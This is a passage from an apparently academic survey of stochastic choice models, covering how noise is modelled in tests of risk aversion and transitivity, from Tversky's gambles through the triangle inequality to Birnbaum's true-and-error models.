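This happens because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number leaves her preferences unchanged, but it changes the size of the differences relative to the noise. With this formula, the utility function becomes very flat at high values of ρ. At a payoff of 100, its slope is 0.1 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.0001 when ρ = 2. As ρ rises, the sure 100 becomes more attractive in money terms, but its advantage in utility shrinks until the choice depends mostly on noise.

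Wilcox showed that the problem affects several common ways of scaling utility. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that it can also prevent a researcher from identifying a person's risk aversion. In the example, someone who takes the sure 100 in 57% of choices could have ρ = 1 or ρ = 0.01, which is almost no risk aversion. Repeating the question more times would not show which value is right.

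### Proposed remedies

Contextual utility rescales the value difference by the gap between the best and worst prizes in the pair:

p(x,y) = F((v(x) − v(y)) / (u(best prize) − u(worst prize))).

Wilcox took the idea from research on perception, where people confuse two tones more often when the experiment uses a wider range of tones. In the last column of the table, the more risk-averse person now takes the sure amount more often. Wilcox proved that this ordering holds for every pair of options with the same average payoff and at most three different prizes, as long as the more risk-averse person is not also noisier. Apesteguia and Ballester showed that it can fail with more than three prizes.

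Some researchers recommend the random preference model, in which each person draws a value of ρ, the degree of risk aversion, before every choice. A person who tends to draw higher values will choose safer options more often. However, if two lotteries have the same average payoff and one spreads the prizes further apart, every risk-averse utility function gives the safer one a higher expected utility. The model therefore predicts that a risk-averse person will always choose the safer lottery, so researchers usually add a tremble, a small probability of choosing at random, to allow for exceptions.

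Another approach is to keep Fechnerian noise but estimate its size for each person. Wilcox tried this with data from John Hey's 2001 experiment, in which 53 people made 500 choices each. People with a higher ρ also had a higher estimated λ, and the relationship was just strong enough to restore the correct ordering at that experiment's stakes of £0 to £150. But it would not have been strong enough for lotteries with prizes of £100, £150 and £200.

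In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) nevertheless argue that the problem arises only under restrictive assumptions about the noise. If a researcher estimates ρ and λ together, λ absorbs the changes in the scale of utility. Estimates can be distorted when groups of tasks differ in scale but the researcher assumes the same noise for all of them. Their simulations suggest that allowing the noise to vary between groups solves this. Keffert and Schweizer found something similar when they compared several models on data from a 2008 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues. The standard model's estimates of individual risk aversion were compressed into a narrow range when it assumed the same noise for everyone, but mostly agreed with those from random preference when it allowed separate noise for each person.

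Good estimates at one level of stakes do not guarantee good predictions at another. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) illustrates this with two people, Anne and Bob. Anne is more risk-averse (ρ = 0.8, against 0.3 for Bob), and her choices are less noisy (noise variance 0.5, against 1). When they choose between a sure $14 and an even chance of $6 or $22, Anne takes the sure amount 64% of the time and Bob 63%. When all the amounts triple, these rates rise to 68% for Anne and 77% for Bob. Tripling the stakes multiplies a utility difference by 3^(1 − ρ), which is about 1.2 for Anne and 2.2 for Bob, so a large enough increase in stakes will make Bob look more cautious than Anne, however little noise there is in her choices.

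Sung and Wincelberg proved that this problem does not depend on the exact form of the noise, which may differ between people and even between pairs, as long as it varies continuously. If A is more risk-averse than B, some pair of lotteries will produce a reversal under every such form of noise exactly when the ratio

u_B''(z) / u_A''(z)

has no upper limit. The double prime denotes the second derivative, which measures how sharply the utility function bends. With the standard formula and coefficients a and b, the ratio is (b/a) × z^(a − b), which grows without limit as z increases because a is larger than b.

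Their remedy is to change the utility functions. For example, a researcher can assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same two functions and that people differ only in the weights. If everyone gives both functions some weight, the ratio then has an upper limit, so some forms of noise avoid reversals.

Keffert and Schweizer think critics of Fechnerian noise sometimes ask for too much when they require a more risk-averse person to choose the safer lottery more often. For example, one lottery gives an even chance of 50 or 150, and a second replaces the 150 with an even chance of 100 or 200. The second lottery is riskier but has the same worst outcome. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, so she is nearly indifferent between the two, while a moderately risk-averse person may prefer the safer one more strongly. A model can then reasonably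 predict that the extremely risk-averse person will choose the safer lottery less often.

They propose adding noise to the amount of money that would make the worse option as good as the better one, so that choice probabilities rise with risk aversion whenever this amount does. Their argument does not justify the predictions for the sure 100, where the amount rises steadily from 0 to about 21 as ρ goes from 0 to 2. Estimating each person's noise seems adequate for a study that keeps to one range of stakes, but it is a poor basis for predicting the same people's choices at much higher stakes.

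### Why the same choices can pass or fail

Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. If her errors are trembles with a rate below one half, or Fechnerian noise, she must choose the option she prefers more than half the time. Her choices would then reveal a preference cycle, which violates transitivity. Under random preference, her choices would not violate transitivity, because she could be drawing one of three transitive rankings before each choice, like the person in the earlier example.

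The conclusion about expected utility can change in the same way. Suppose the square-root chooser has three options: the sure 16, the 80% chance of 21, and a coin flip that decides which of the two she gets. Under expected utility, the coin flip's value is halfway between those of the other two. Random expected utility therefore predicts that she will never choose it, unless she draws a utility function that makes her exactly indifferent. Adding a tremble hardly helps if she chooses the coin flip often. For example, if she chose it 29% of the time, she would have to be picking at random 87% of the time.

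With logit noise, the probability of choosing each option is proportional to exp(λv). If λ = 4, she will take the sure 16 in 56% of choices, the coin flip in 29% and the 80% chance of 21 in 15%. Given these proportions, a researcher who assumed random preference would reject expected utility, while one who assumed logit noise would accept it. A third might conclude that she likes to randomize. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak pointed out in 1963 that choices like these can be evidence against one random version of expected utility and for another.

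Researchers can avoid the dispute by testing a prediction that several error models share. Echenique and Tserenjigmid classified tests of the common ratio effect by the error models under which each test is fair. Checking whether people choose the safer option equally often in both pairs is a fair test under random expected utility, but not under Fechnerian noise. Checking whether people choose the safer option more than half the time in both pairs, or in neither, is fair under both models. But majority choices can be misleading when the axiom is transitivity, as in the example of the person who draws one of three rankings.

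Allowing for more kinds of noise also makes real violations harder to detect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid showed this with simulated choices based on prospect theory, a rival to expected utility that allows the common ratio effect. A test that allowed for arbitrary noise had very little power to reject expected utility, even though the simulated choosers did not follow it.

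## Testing transitivity with choice proportions

To test transitivity, a researcher can estimate a person's choice probability for each pair of options and check whether someone with transitive preferences could have produced those probabilities. Researchers have mainly used two conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which option the person chooses more often in each pair, while the triangle inequality also depends on how much more often. Each condition follows from transitivity under a particular model of error, so a person with transitive preferences can violate it if that model is wrong.

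### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles on purpose. He suspected that people ignore small differences in probability, and built five gambles in which this habit would lead them in a circle:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
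| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the payoff as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighboring gambles differed by 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on a disc, so Tversky expected people to choose between them by payoff. Between a and e the difference is easy to see, and he expected people to take e, which has better odds and a higher average payoff. A person who does both chooses a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a. Tversky called a rule like this a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares the options on one attribute first, and turns to a second only if the difference on the first is too small to matter.

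Since not everyone uses such a rule, Tversky first gave 18 Harvard students the neighboring pairs and the pair a and e, three times each. He kept the eight who usually chose the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times in total, with unrelated gambles mixed in.

Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student chose more than half the time. Under this definition, transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity: if x is chosen over y and y over z at least half the time, x must be chosen over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this condition, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky rejected it at the 5% level for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%,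 and e over a 85%. Another said in an interview that he went by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

Tversky argued that selecting the students in advance doesn't affect whether a given student violates the condition. This seems right, because he selected them on separate choices. But because they were selected, we can't infer much about how common such violations are from finding them in six of the eight. In a later session, 13 of 36 new students met the selection criterion with the same gambles. Only 6 met it when he made the differences in probability larger, and 8 when he made the differences in payoff smaller.

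### The statistical correction

To test each student's choices, Tversky set every proportion that violated transitivity to one half and calculated how much worse the new proportions fitted the data. He then compared the loss of fit with a chi-square distribution, as in an ordinary likelihood-ratio test. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, showed that the chi-square distribution is wrong for this test.

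The difficulty arises at the boundary of the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a person chooses x over y with a probability of at least one half, and her true probability is exactly one half. In about half of all samples she will choose x more often than y, so the hypothesis will fit perfectly and the test statistic will be zero, whereas a chi-square statistic is almost never exactly zero. With five gambles, weak stochastic transitivity sets many such limits at once, and the correct distribution depends on how these limits intersect. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) reports that all but one of Tversky's violations lost their statistical significance when an appropriate distribution was used.

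The correction attracted little notice. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. In 2005, Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson himself reanalyzed the data with Bayesian methods and found more support for Tversky's account than for the other models they compared. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out models in which a person's ranking changes from one choice to the next.

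### Majority cycles from transitive rankings

Those models matter because the person in the earlier examples, who draws one of three transitive rankings before each choice, violates weak stochastic transitivity:

| Ranking drawn | Choice from x and y | Choice from y and z | Choice from z and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | y | x |
| y, z, x | y | y | z |
| z, x, y | x | z | z |

She chooses x more often in the first column and y more often in the second, so she would have to choose x over z at least half the time, but she does so only a third of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in 1785 for voters who decide by majority; here, one person's states of mind at different moments take the place of the voters.

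Regenwetter and colleagues give the everyday example of a professor who always meets a student at whichever of two suggested places is closer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her ranking of the three possible places changes with the day, and over a term her choices form a majority cycle.

Tversky wrote that inconsistency alone cannot explain violations of weak stochastic transitivity. This is true if a person has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair. But Tversky also attributed varying answers to momentary fluctuations in how people evaluate the options, and such fluctuations can produce the cycle in the table on their own.

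### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x". If every choice follows some ranking, the average number of true statements must also lie between one and two, however often the person changes her mind:

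1 ≤ p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2.

The person with three rankings scores exactly 2, so she passes. A second professor in the same article chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but he scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so he fails.

For up to five options, the reverse also holds, so if every triple satisfies the inequality, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those choice probabilities. Five options give ten triples and 20 inequalities to check. The number of constraints then grows quickly, to 910 for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight, which is one reason experimenters rarely use more than five.

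The triangle inequality is a stricter test of random preference than it looks, even though the model lets people change their minds at will and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden once described it as difficult to reject. With three options, the triangle inequality permits two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity permits three quarters. With five options, these shares fall to 5% and 12%.

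### Results for people and birds

Regenwetter and colleagues first applied the test to 107 sets of pooled data from earlier experiments, in which many people had answered each question. Twelve sets broke the inequality and four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The researchers put little weight on this result, partly because some of the experiments had let people go back and change their answers. Pooling can also hide real cycles, since the choices of people with opposite cycles cancel out.

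Tversky's data are more informative because he recorded each student's choices separately. Six of the eight students broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01). That student chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, which adds up to 2.35. The student whose five-step cycle appears above broke six inequalities, but only by small amounts (the highest sum was 2.15), and his result was far from significant (p = 0.34). Another student broke only one inequality but had a lower p-value of 0.20, so more violations do not necessarily mean stronger evidence.

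Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the one significant result may be a false alarm, because Tversky had picked the eight students for their apparent intransitivity. But he picked them based on a separate set of choices, so the selection does not make the later p-values less reliable. Another student had a p-value of 0.05. If all eight students satisfied the condition, two or more would have p-values of 0.05 or lower about 6% of the time, so Tversky's data are only weak evidence of real violations.

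Other data on individuals are mixed. An experiment by Rung-Ching Tsai and Ulf Böckenholt produced no significant violations among five people, but four of the 12 birds in a study by Thomas Waite violated the inequality significantly, many more than chance would explain.

For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 University of Illinois students without preselecting them. The students chose between gambles from three sets of five: Tversky's gambles converted to 2007 dollars, a set in which every gamble paid $8.80 on average, and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Each student faced every pair within each set 20 times and made 818 choices in total, including practice and filler questions. One of those choices was played for real.

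This gave 54 sets of choices, and in 34 of them the proportions satisfied both conditions exactly. The violations were statistically significant in only five sets, two for the triangle inequality and three others for weak stochastic transitivity. Since 54 tests of each condition at the 5% level should produce two or three false alarms per condition, Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

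This conclusion looks sound for most of the students, but both violations of the triangle inequality came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If false alarms occur independently, the chance that any of the 18 students would have two results that extreme is about 0.5%, so this student's choices probably do break the inequality. The cause need not be a preference cycle, because a stable cycle with low error rates would also have produced a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, and this student had none.

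### How errors break the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality does not account for errors, so uneven trembles like those described earlier can violate it. Suppose a person always ranks x above y and y above z, but errs 5% of the time on x and y, 5% on y and z, and 25% on x and z. Her proportions of choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which exceeds the limit of 2. Yet she satisfies weak stochastic transitivity because she chooses x over z 75% of the time.

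In general, a person with this ranking and error rates e(x,y), e(y,z) and e(x,z) scores

2 + e(x,z) − e(x,y) − e(y,z).

Her choices violate the inequality whenever she errs more often on the pair x and z than on the other two pairs combined. Fechnerian noise cannot cause this, because it makes errors rarest on x and z. For a violation to occur, errors would have to depend on how hard the options are to compare as well as on their values.

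Even then, the difficulty has to take an unusual form. Si discusses models that divide the difference in value by a measure of comparison difficulty. If difficulty behaves like a distance, comparing x with z is never harder than the sum of the difficulties of comparing x with y and y with z. Choices then satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which roughly means that x is chosen over z at least as often as the smaller of the proportions for x over y and y over z. The proportions for x over y, y over z and z over x therefore cannot add up to more than 2. A person with a fixed ranking can break the triangle inequality only if they find one comparison harder than the other two together, perhaps because that question is easy to misread.

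### What the tests can reject

The next table compares this person with four other choosers.

| Chooser | x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, errors of 5%, 5% and 25% | 95% | 95% | 75% | Holds | 2.15, fails |
| Three rankings, each a third of the time | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | 2.00, holds |
| Real cycle, errors of 11.3% | 89% | 89% | 11% | Fails | 2.66, fails |
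| Real cycle, errors of 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | 1.80, holds |
| Real cycle half the time, its reverse otherwise | 50% | 50% | 50% | Holds | 1.50, holds |

When weak stochastic transitivity fails, a researcher can reject the joint assumption that the person has one fixed ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that lopsided noise could make someone choose the lower-ranked option in a pair most of the time, so a majority cycle could appear even with a fixed ranking.

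When the triangle inequality fails, a researcher can reject the hypothesis that every answer is error-free and follows a transitive ranking. The statistical test also assumes that repeated answers are independent. Birnbaum (2011) disputes this assumption in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than either of these, and the first two choosers in the table violate it. A violation is evidence against models in which choices depend only on the options' positions on a single scale of value, but not against transitivity itself. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the condition to test whether independent noise around one set of values can explain a language model's choices.

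Most experiments also force people to choose, which rules out answers such as "I don't mind" or "I can't compare them". Someone might prefer x to y, be unable to compare either with z, and pick y over z and z over x out of habit. Her choices would form a perfect cycle, although her only preference is for x over y. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say that they are indifferent. When Regenwetter and Davis-Stober did so in a separate experiment, mixtures of transitive preferences that allowed ties again explained the answers.

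### Statistical power

The last two rows of the table show that real cycles can pass the triangle test even with unlimited data. With limited data, the test will miss others. Suppose that an experimenter asks about each pair in one triple 20 times. If the triangle inequality holds, at most 40 of the 60 answers should follow the cycle on average, and 47 or more will do so less than 5% of the time. An experimenter who rejects the inequality at 47 will detect a stable cycle about this often:

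| Error rate | Switching rate | Chance of detecting the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 20% | 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 70% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 33.3% | 44% | 3% |

Twenty repetitions are enough to detect most stable cycles of this kind at the switching rates common in experiments (15% to 30%), but not if a person switches more often or follows the cycle only some of the time. If she follows it in a quarter of her choices and otherwise draws each of the six rankings with equal probability, her score is about 1.9, and no number of repetitions will reveal the cycle.

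Regenwetter and colleagues estimated the power of their test by drawing 1,000 combinations of choice probabilities at random from those that break the inequality. With 20 repetitions per pair, the test correctly rejected the inequality in 76.6% of cases. This average probably overstates the test's power, because with five gambles, 95% of all combinations break the inequality, and many of them look nothing like the choices of a person who is mostly consistent but has one weak cycle. Their experiment is good evidence against frequent, stable cycles, but much weaker evidence against mild or occasional ones.

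Weak stochastic transitivity has the opposite problem if researchers simply count violations. A person who is indifferent among five gambles and picks at random has an 88% chance of showing at least one majority cycle if each pair is repeated an odd number of times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found violations in 21% and 15% of the possible cycles in two existing data sets. They used response times to separate the genuine violations from noise.

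### Recent tests

Several newer studies have looked for choices that break both conditions. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used triples in which each lottery is likely to pay more than the next, such as the one with prizes of 15, 15 and 3 described earlier. They reported that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference. Birnbaum replied that people whose rankings change and who also make errors could have produced the same choices.

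An example from Si shows how this can happen. Suppose that a group chooses x over y 65% of the time, y over z 65% of the time, and x over z only 10% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle and the triangle sum is 2.2, so the group fails both tests. But half of its members may rank the options z, x, y and the other half y, z, x. If everyone errs 10% of the time when choosing between neighboring options in their ranking, and 40% of the time when choosing between the best and worst, the group will choose in exactly these proportions. One person who switches between the two rankings could also produce them.

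Other researchers have tried to explain the violations by how people compare options. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard and colleagues (2024) developed a model in which the chooser weighs the differences on each attribute and adds them up, and they worked out which parameter values violate each condition. Such a rule can produce a cycle. For example, someone comparing two gambles from Tversky's set might give one gamble 5 points for each step by which its payoff is higher, and the other 2 points times the square of the number of steps by which its probability is higher. Unlike the person with a lexicographic semiorder, she never ignores a difference. When the gambles are two steps apart, the one with the higher payoff gets 10 points and the other gets 8, so she chooses a over c and c over e. When they are four steps apart, the one with the higher payoff gets 20 points and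 the other gets 32, so she chooses e over a.

If cycles come from comparing options attribute by attribute, people should show fewer of them when they evaluate each option as a whole, because overall values cannot form a circle. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) describes three experiments on this idea, including a preregistered replication. The experimenters applied the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend and found violations, though people differed widely. People satisfied transitivity much more often when the display made it easy to combine the information about each option. In *Violations of choice transitivity depend on "within-attribute" vs. "within-alternative" processes* (2023), apparently an earlier version, the experimenters grouped the same information by attribute or by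 option, and grouping by attribute produced more violations.

This is better evidence for real intransitivity than a count of violations from a single display, because the change follows from a theory of how cycles arise. Two choice rules that predict particular violations also explained the observed violations. Still, the display could have affected errors instead of preferences. Grouping by attribute might make some pairs much harder to compare than others, and sufficiently unequal errors violate the triangle inequality even when preferences contain no cycle. Choice proportions alone cannot rule this out, because they do not show which answers a person gave together.

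## Estimating true patterns and error rates

True-and-error models use the combination of answers each person gives in a session, which choice proportions leave out. Experimenters ask each question at least twice within a short session and record each person's complete set of answers. They can then estimate how often people truly hold each preference pattern, including cyclic ones, and how often people err on each question.

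Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces the approach to a 1971 article by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Later versions assumed the same error rate for every question. Sopher and Gigliotti dropped that assumption, but their model had more unknowns than their data could determine. In 2004, Birnbaum solved this problem by repeating each question within a session and using the repetitions to measure its error rate.

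### One question, two answers

The simplest case is a single question. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) gives an example in which 100 people choose between A and B twice, with other questions in between. Of these, 65 choose A both times, 15 choose B both times, and 20 switch, ten in each direction.

The model assumes that each person's preference stays the same during the session and that her two answers go wrong independently, each with probability e. If a share p of the group truly prefers A, the probabilities are:

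P(A twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B twice) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(A then B) = P(B then A) = e(1 − e)

A switching rate of 20% again gives an error rate of 0.113. Since 75% of all answers favor A, p × 0.887 + (1 − p) × 0.113 must equal 0.75, so p, the share of the group that truly prefers A, is about 82%. Errors alone would not explain these answers, because if everyone preferred A and erred 25% of the time, only about six people would choose B twice, but 15 did.

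The data can also contradict the model, which predicts equal numbers of switches in each direction. If 5 people had switched from A to B and 20 from B to A, Birnbaum would have rejected the model.

### From single answers to patterns

To test transitivity, experimenters ask three questions (x or y, y or z, z or x) twice each in a block, a short run of questions with unrelated ones mixed in. Three answers can form eight patterns, so two rounds can combine in 64 ways. Two of the eight patterns are cycles.

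Each question has its own error rate: e₁, e₂ or e₃. For a person with true pattern t, the probability q(r,t) of giving the answers r is a product of three terms. Each term is 1 − e for an answer that matches her true preference and e for one that does not, with the error rate for that question. If p(t) is the share of people who hold pattern t, the probability of seeing the same answers r in both rounds is

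P(r twice) = Σ p(t) × q(r,t)²,

where the sum runs over all eight patterns. For the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x, the sum begins

p(cycle) × (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²(1 − e₃)² + p(ranking x, y, z) × (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²e₃² + …

and has six more terms of the same kind. A computer program searches for the shares and error rates that make the 64 observed frequencies most likely. The eight shares add up to one, so the model has ten free numbers to explain 63 independent frequencies, which leaves 53 degrees of freedom to test whether it fits at all. To test transitivity, researchers fit the model again with the shares of both cycles set to zero and check how much worse the fit becomes.

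Repetition helps because a true cycle recurs much more often than an accidental one. Suppose that everyone errs with probability 0.113 on every question. As in the earlier example, a person who ranks x above y and y above z will then give the cycle 8.9% of the time, by erring only on the choice between x and z. She gives it in both rounds only if she makes that same single error twice, which has probability 0.089², or about 0.008. A person who truly holds the cycle gives it in both rounds if she answers all six questions correctly, which has probability 0.887⁶, or about 0.49.

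| Group | Gives the cycle in one round | Gives the cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks x, y, z | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Everyone truly holds the cycle | 69.8% | 48.7% |
| 5% truly hold the cycle, 95% rank x, y, z | 11.9% | 3.2% |

If 5% of the group truly hold the cycle, single cycles become only a third more common, but repeated cycles become four times as common. A researcher who had asked each question once could explain the extra single cycles by assuming an error rate of 15% on x and z. Repeating the questions would rule this out, because that error rate implies a 26% switching rate on the pair and only 1.4% repeated cycles. A repeated cycle still doesn't prove that a particular person truly holds it, since about a quarter of those who repeat it in the mixed group are transitive.

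### Groups, individuals and drifting preferences

The group and individual versions of the model use the same equations, but the shares have different meanings. In the group version, many people attend one session each, and each share is the proportion of people who hold a given pattern. In the individual version, one person attends many sessions and may change her preferences between them, so each share is the proportion of sessions in which she holds a given pattern.

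Neither version describes how preferences change. Birnbaum and a coauthor, L. Wan, therefore added probabilities of moving from each pattern to each other pattern by the next session. Such drift could arise if a setting of the person's decision rule, such as her sensitivity to money α, changes gradually:

α(next session) = w × α(this session) + (1 − w) × a random draw.

If w is 1, she never changes, and if w is 0, she starts afresh every session. For values in between, her answers from neighboring sessions resemble each other more than answers from distant sessions.

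### Birnbaum's experiments

One experiment tested whether people cycle because they notice that one lottery dominates another only when the comparison is simple. It used three lotteries:

| Lottery | Prizes and chances |
|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12 |
| B | 90% chance of $96, 10% chance of $12 |
| C | 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12 |

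A dominates B, and B dominates C, but about 70% of college students choose C over A. People who see that A dominates B and B dominates C, but miss that A dominates C, would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, looked for this cycle with a true-and-error model and found that at most a small share of people truly held it. Frequent violations of dominance in one pair therefore need not produce frequent cycles.

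Butler and Pogrebna's triples, in which always picking the likelier winner leads to a cycle, gave more evidence of real cycles. Their 100 participants answered every question twice, so Birnbaum could reanalyze the data with the group version. Averaged over 11 triples, an estimated 11% of people held the likelier-winner cycle and 18% held its reverse. Assuming that no one truly held a cycle made the fit significantly worse in eight triples, but Birnbaum considered the evidence convincing in only three. In these three, 12 to 26 people gave the reverse cycle both times, and the model estimated that 34% to 51% truly held it.

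The highest estimate, for the triple with prizes of 15, 15 and 3, is also the least reliable. Another 33 people gave the reverse cycle only in the first round and 13 only in the second, although the model predicts equal numbers. Participants had ranked the three lotteries between the rounds, which forces a transitive order and may have changed their preferences. The fitted model also assigned the likelier-winner cycle to 37% of people, although nobody gave it in both rounds. The model fits the other two convincing triples well, so the evidence that some cycles are real does not depend on this one.

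Regret theory predicts the reverse cycle. Under this theory, people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had. For example, a chance of getting 27 instead of 10 may outweigh two equally likely chances of getting 5 instead of 10.

Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, agreed that the evidence for the reverse cycle was stronger and found the reanalysis largely consistent with the original results. He and Pogrebna had not predicted a direction, because their lotteries also resembled ones that usually produce regret cycles. But he rejected Birnbaum's suggestion that intransitivity might be like friction in a physics laboratory, a real effect that merely complicates studying the main principles. He pointed out that only one of the 78 basic types of two-player game with two options each is a prisoner's dilemma, yet social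 scientists have learned a great deal from it.

Butler also argued that someone who wants the likelier winner would do worse by obeying transitivity on these triples. His argument does not justify the reverse cycle, because someone who follows that cycle in the triple with prizes of 15, 15 and 3 picks the less likely winner every time.

These data could not show whether a few people cycle consistently or many people cycle now and then. To find out, Birnbaum gave four of the triples to 24 psychology students in April 2020. They answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 short online sessions. He set aside two students who seemed to answer at random.

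Twenty of the other 22 people gave a transitive pattern most often. But seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time. Three held the likelier-winner cycle in an estimated 34%, 52% and 95% of cases, and four held its reverse in an estimated 8% to 33%. At the 1% significance level Birnbaum used, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average among 22 people. Only the student with the 95% estimate answered as if always picking the likelier winner.

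Choice proportions can hide an intransitive pattern, as they did for another of the seven. This student gave various patterns, most of them transitive, for 21 sessions, and then gave the likelier-winner cycle in 71 of the last 72 sets of answers. Yet the student's choice proportions, averaged over the whole experiment, satisfied the triangle inequality in all four triples (the sums were 1.78, 1.78, 1.58 and 1.52) and did not significantly violate weak stochastic transitivity.

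Such a late change may be a strategy the student learned during the experiment. The display listed each lottery's prizes under three colors, so it was easy to count the colors on which one lottery paid more. Birnbaum acknowledges that the design may have created some of the cycles. Five other students chose a clearly dominated lottery more than half the time, apparently because they had got used to picking the option with the narrower range of prizes. A "true" pattern in this model is one that a person follows systematically in the experiment. She may not follow it elsewhere, or still endorse it if someone explains the problem to her.

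In the 2023 study, Birnbaum gave the same four triples to 260 students, who answered each question twice in each of two blocks. He analyzed 40 inconsistent students separately. For the other 220, the model's estimate was that only 3% of patterns were truly cyclic, with 1% following the likelier-winner cycle and 2% its reverse. These students repeated a cycle within a block in 41 of 1,760 cases, whereas a purely transitive model with errors predicts about 10.

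Birnbaum also tried a version with two error rates per question, one for each true preference, because unequal error rates might have produced the apparent cycles. The estimate for true cycles remained 3%. The 40 inconsistent students showed almost no true cycles, and including them did not change the rounded estimate.

| Data | People | Answers per question | Estimated true cycles in the same four triples |
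|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Pogrebna, reanalyzed | 100 | 2 | 44% |
| Experiment with 30 sessions | 22 | 60 | 14% |
| 2023 study | 220 | 4 | 3% |

Some decline was likely, because Birnbaum had chosen the four triples for their high rates in the original data. The 14% comes from only 22 people, so a few consistent cyclers could raise it considerably, and some cycles appeared only after many sessions. The 2023 study also included more questions with a dominated option, which may have encouraged people to compare the lotteries differently. The 3% is probably the best guide to how common these cycles are among students in a short experiment. Birnbaum concludes that such a small effect may be real but should not be the basis for a general theory of decision making.

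### Are repeated answers independent?

The statistical test of the triangle inequality assumes independent answers, but Birnbaum argues that preferences often last for a while and then change. In an example from his 2013 article, a person answers the three questions in each of 20 blocks, giving a cycle in the first 8 blocks and its reverse in the other 12. Every set of answers is cyclic, but the proportion of answers that match the reverse cycle is 0.6 for each question, and the sum of 1.8 satisfies the triangle inequality.

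Birnbaum devised two tests of independence. One checks whether the number of changed answers varies too much between pairs of sessions. The other checks whether answers change more when the sessions are further apart. In the experiment with 30 sessions, the first test rejected independence for everyone except four students who kept to a single pattern. Answers changed more over longer gaps for 21 of the 22 students, significantly so for 15. On average, students switched answers on 13.5% of questions within a session and 18.1% between sessions.

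Birnbaum and J. P. Bahra had earlier found people who reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks. If answers were independent, each reversal would have a probability of at most one half, so the chance of 20 reversals in a given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million.

Birnbaum also reported violations of independence in one of the three gamble sets from Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment. Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defended those data in *Reply* (2013). They counted how often each student's answer changed from one presentation of a question to the next. With 20 presentations and a constant choice probability p, independence implies 38p(1 − p) changes on average. Only 17 of 540 counts (3%) differed significantly from this, no more than expected by chance. Cha and colleagues also applied Birnbaum's tests to the other two gamble sets. No student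 showed violations in all three sets, although their questions had alternated throughout the session.

The defence is weaker than the 3% suggests. If a student picks x in 16 of 20 presentations, the formula that Cha and colleagues used gives a standard error of 2.0 changes, but shuffling those answers at random gives a standard deviation of 1.3. Their test will therefore miss moderate dependence. In their simulations, the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests ranged from 4.2% to 6.4% at a nominal 5%. They criticized the tests for this inaccuracy, but it seems too small to discredit the tests.

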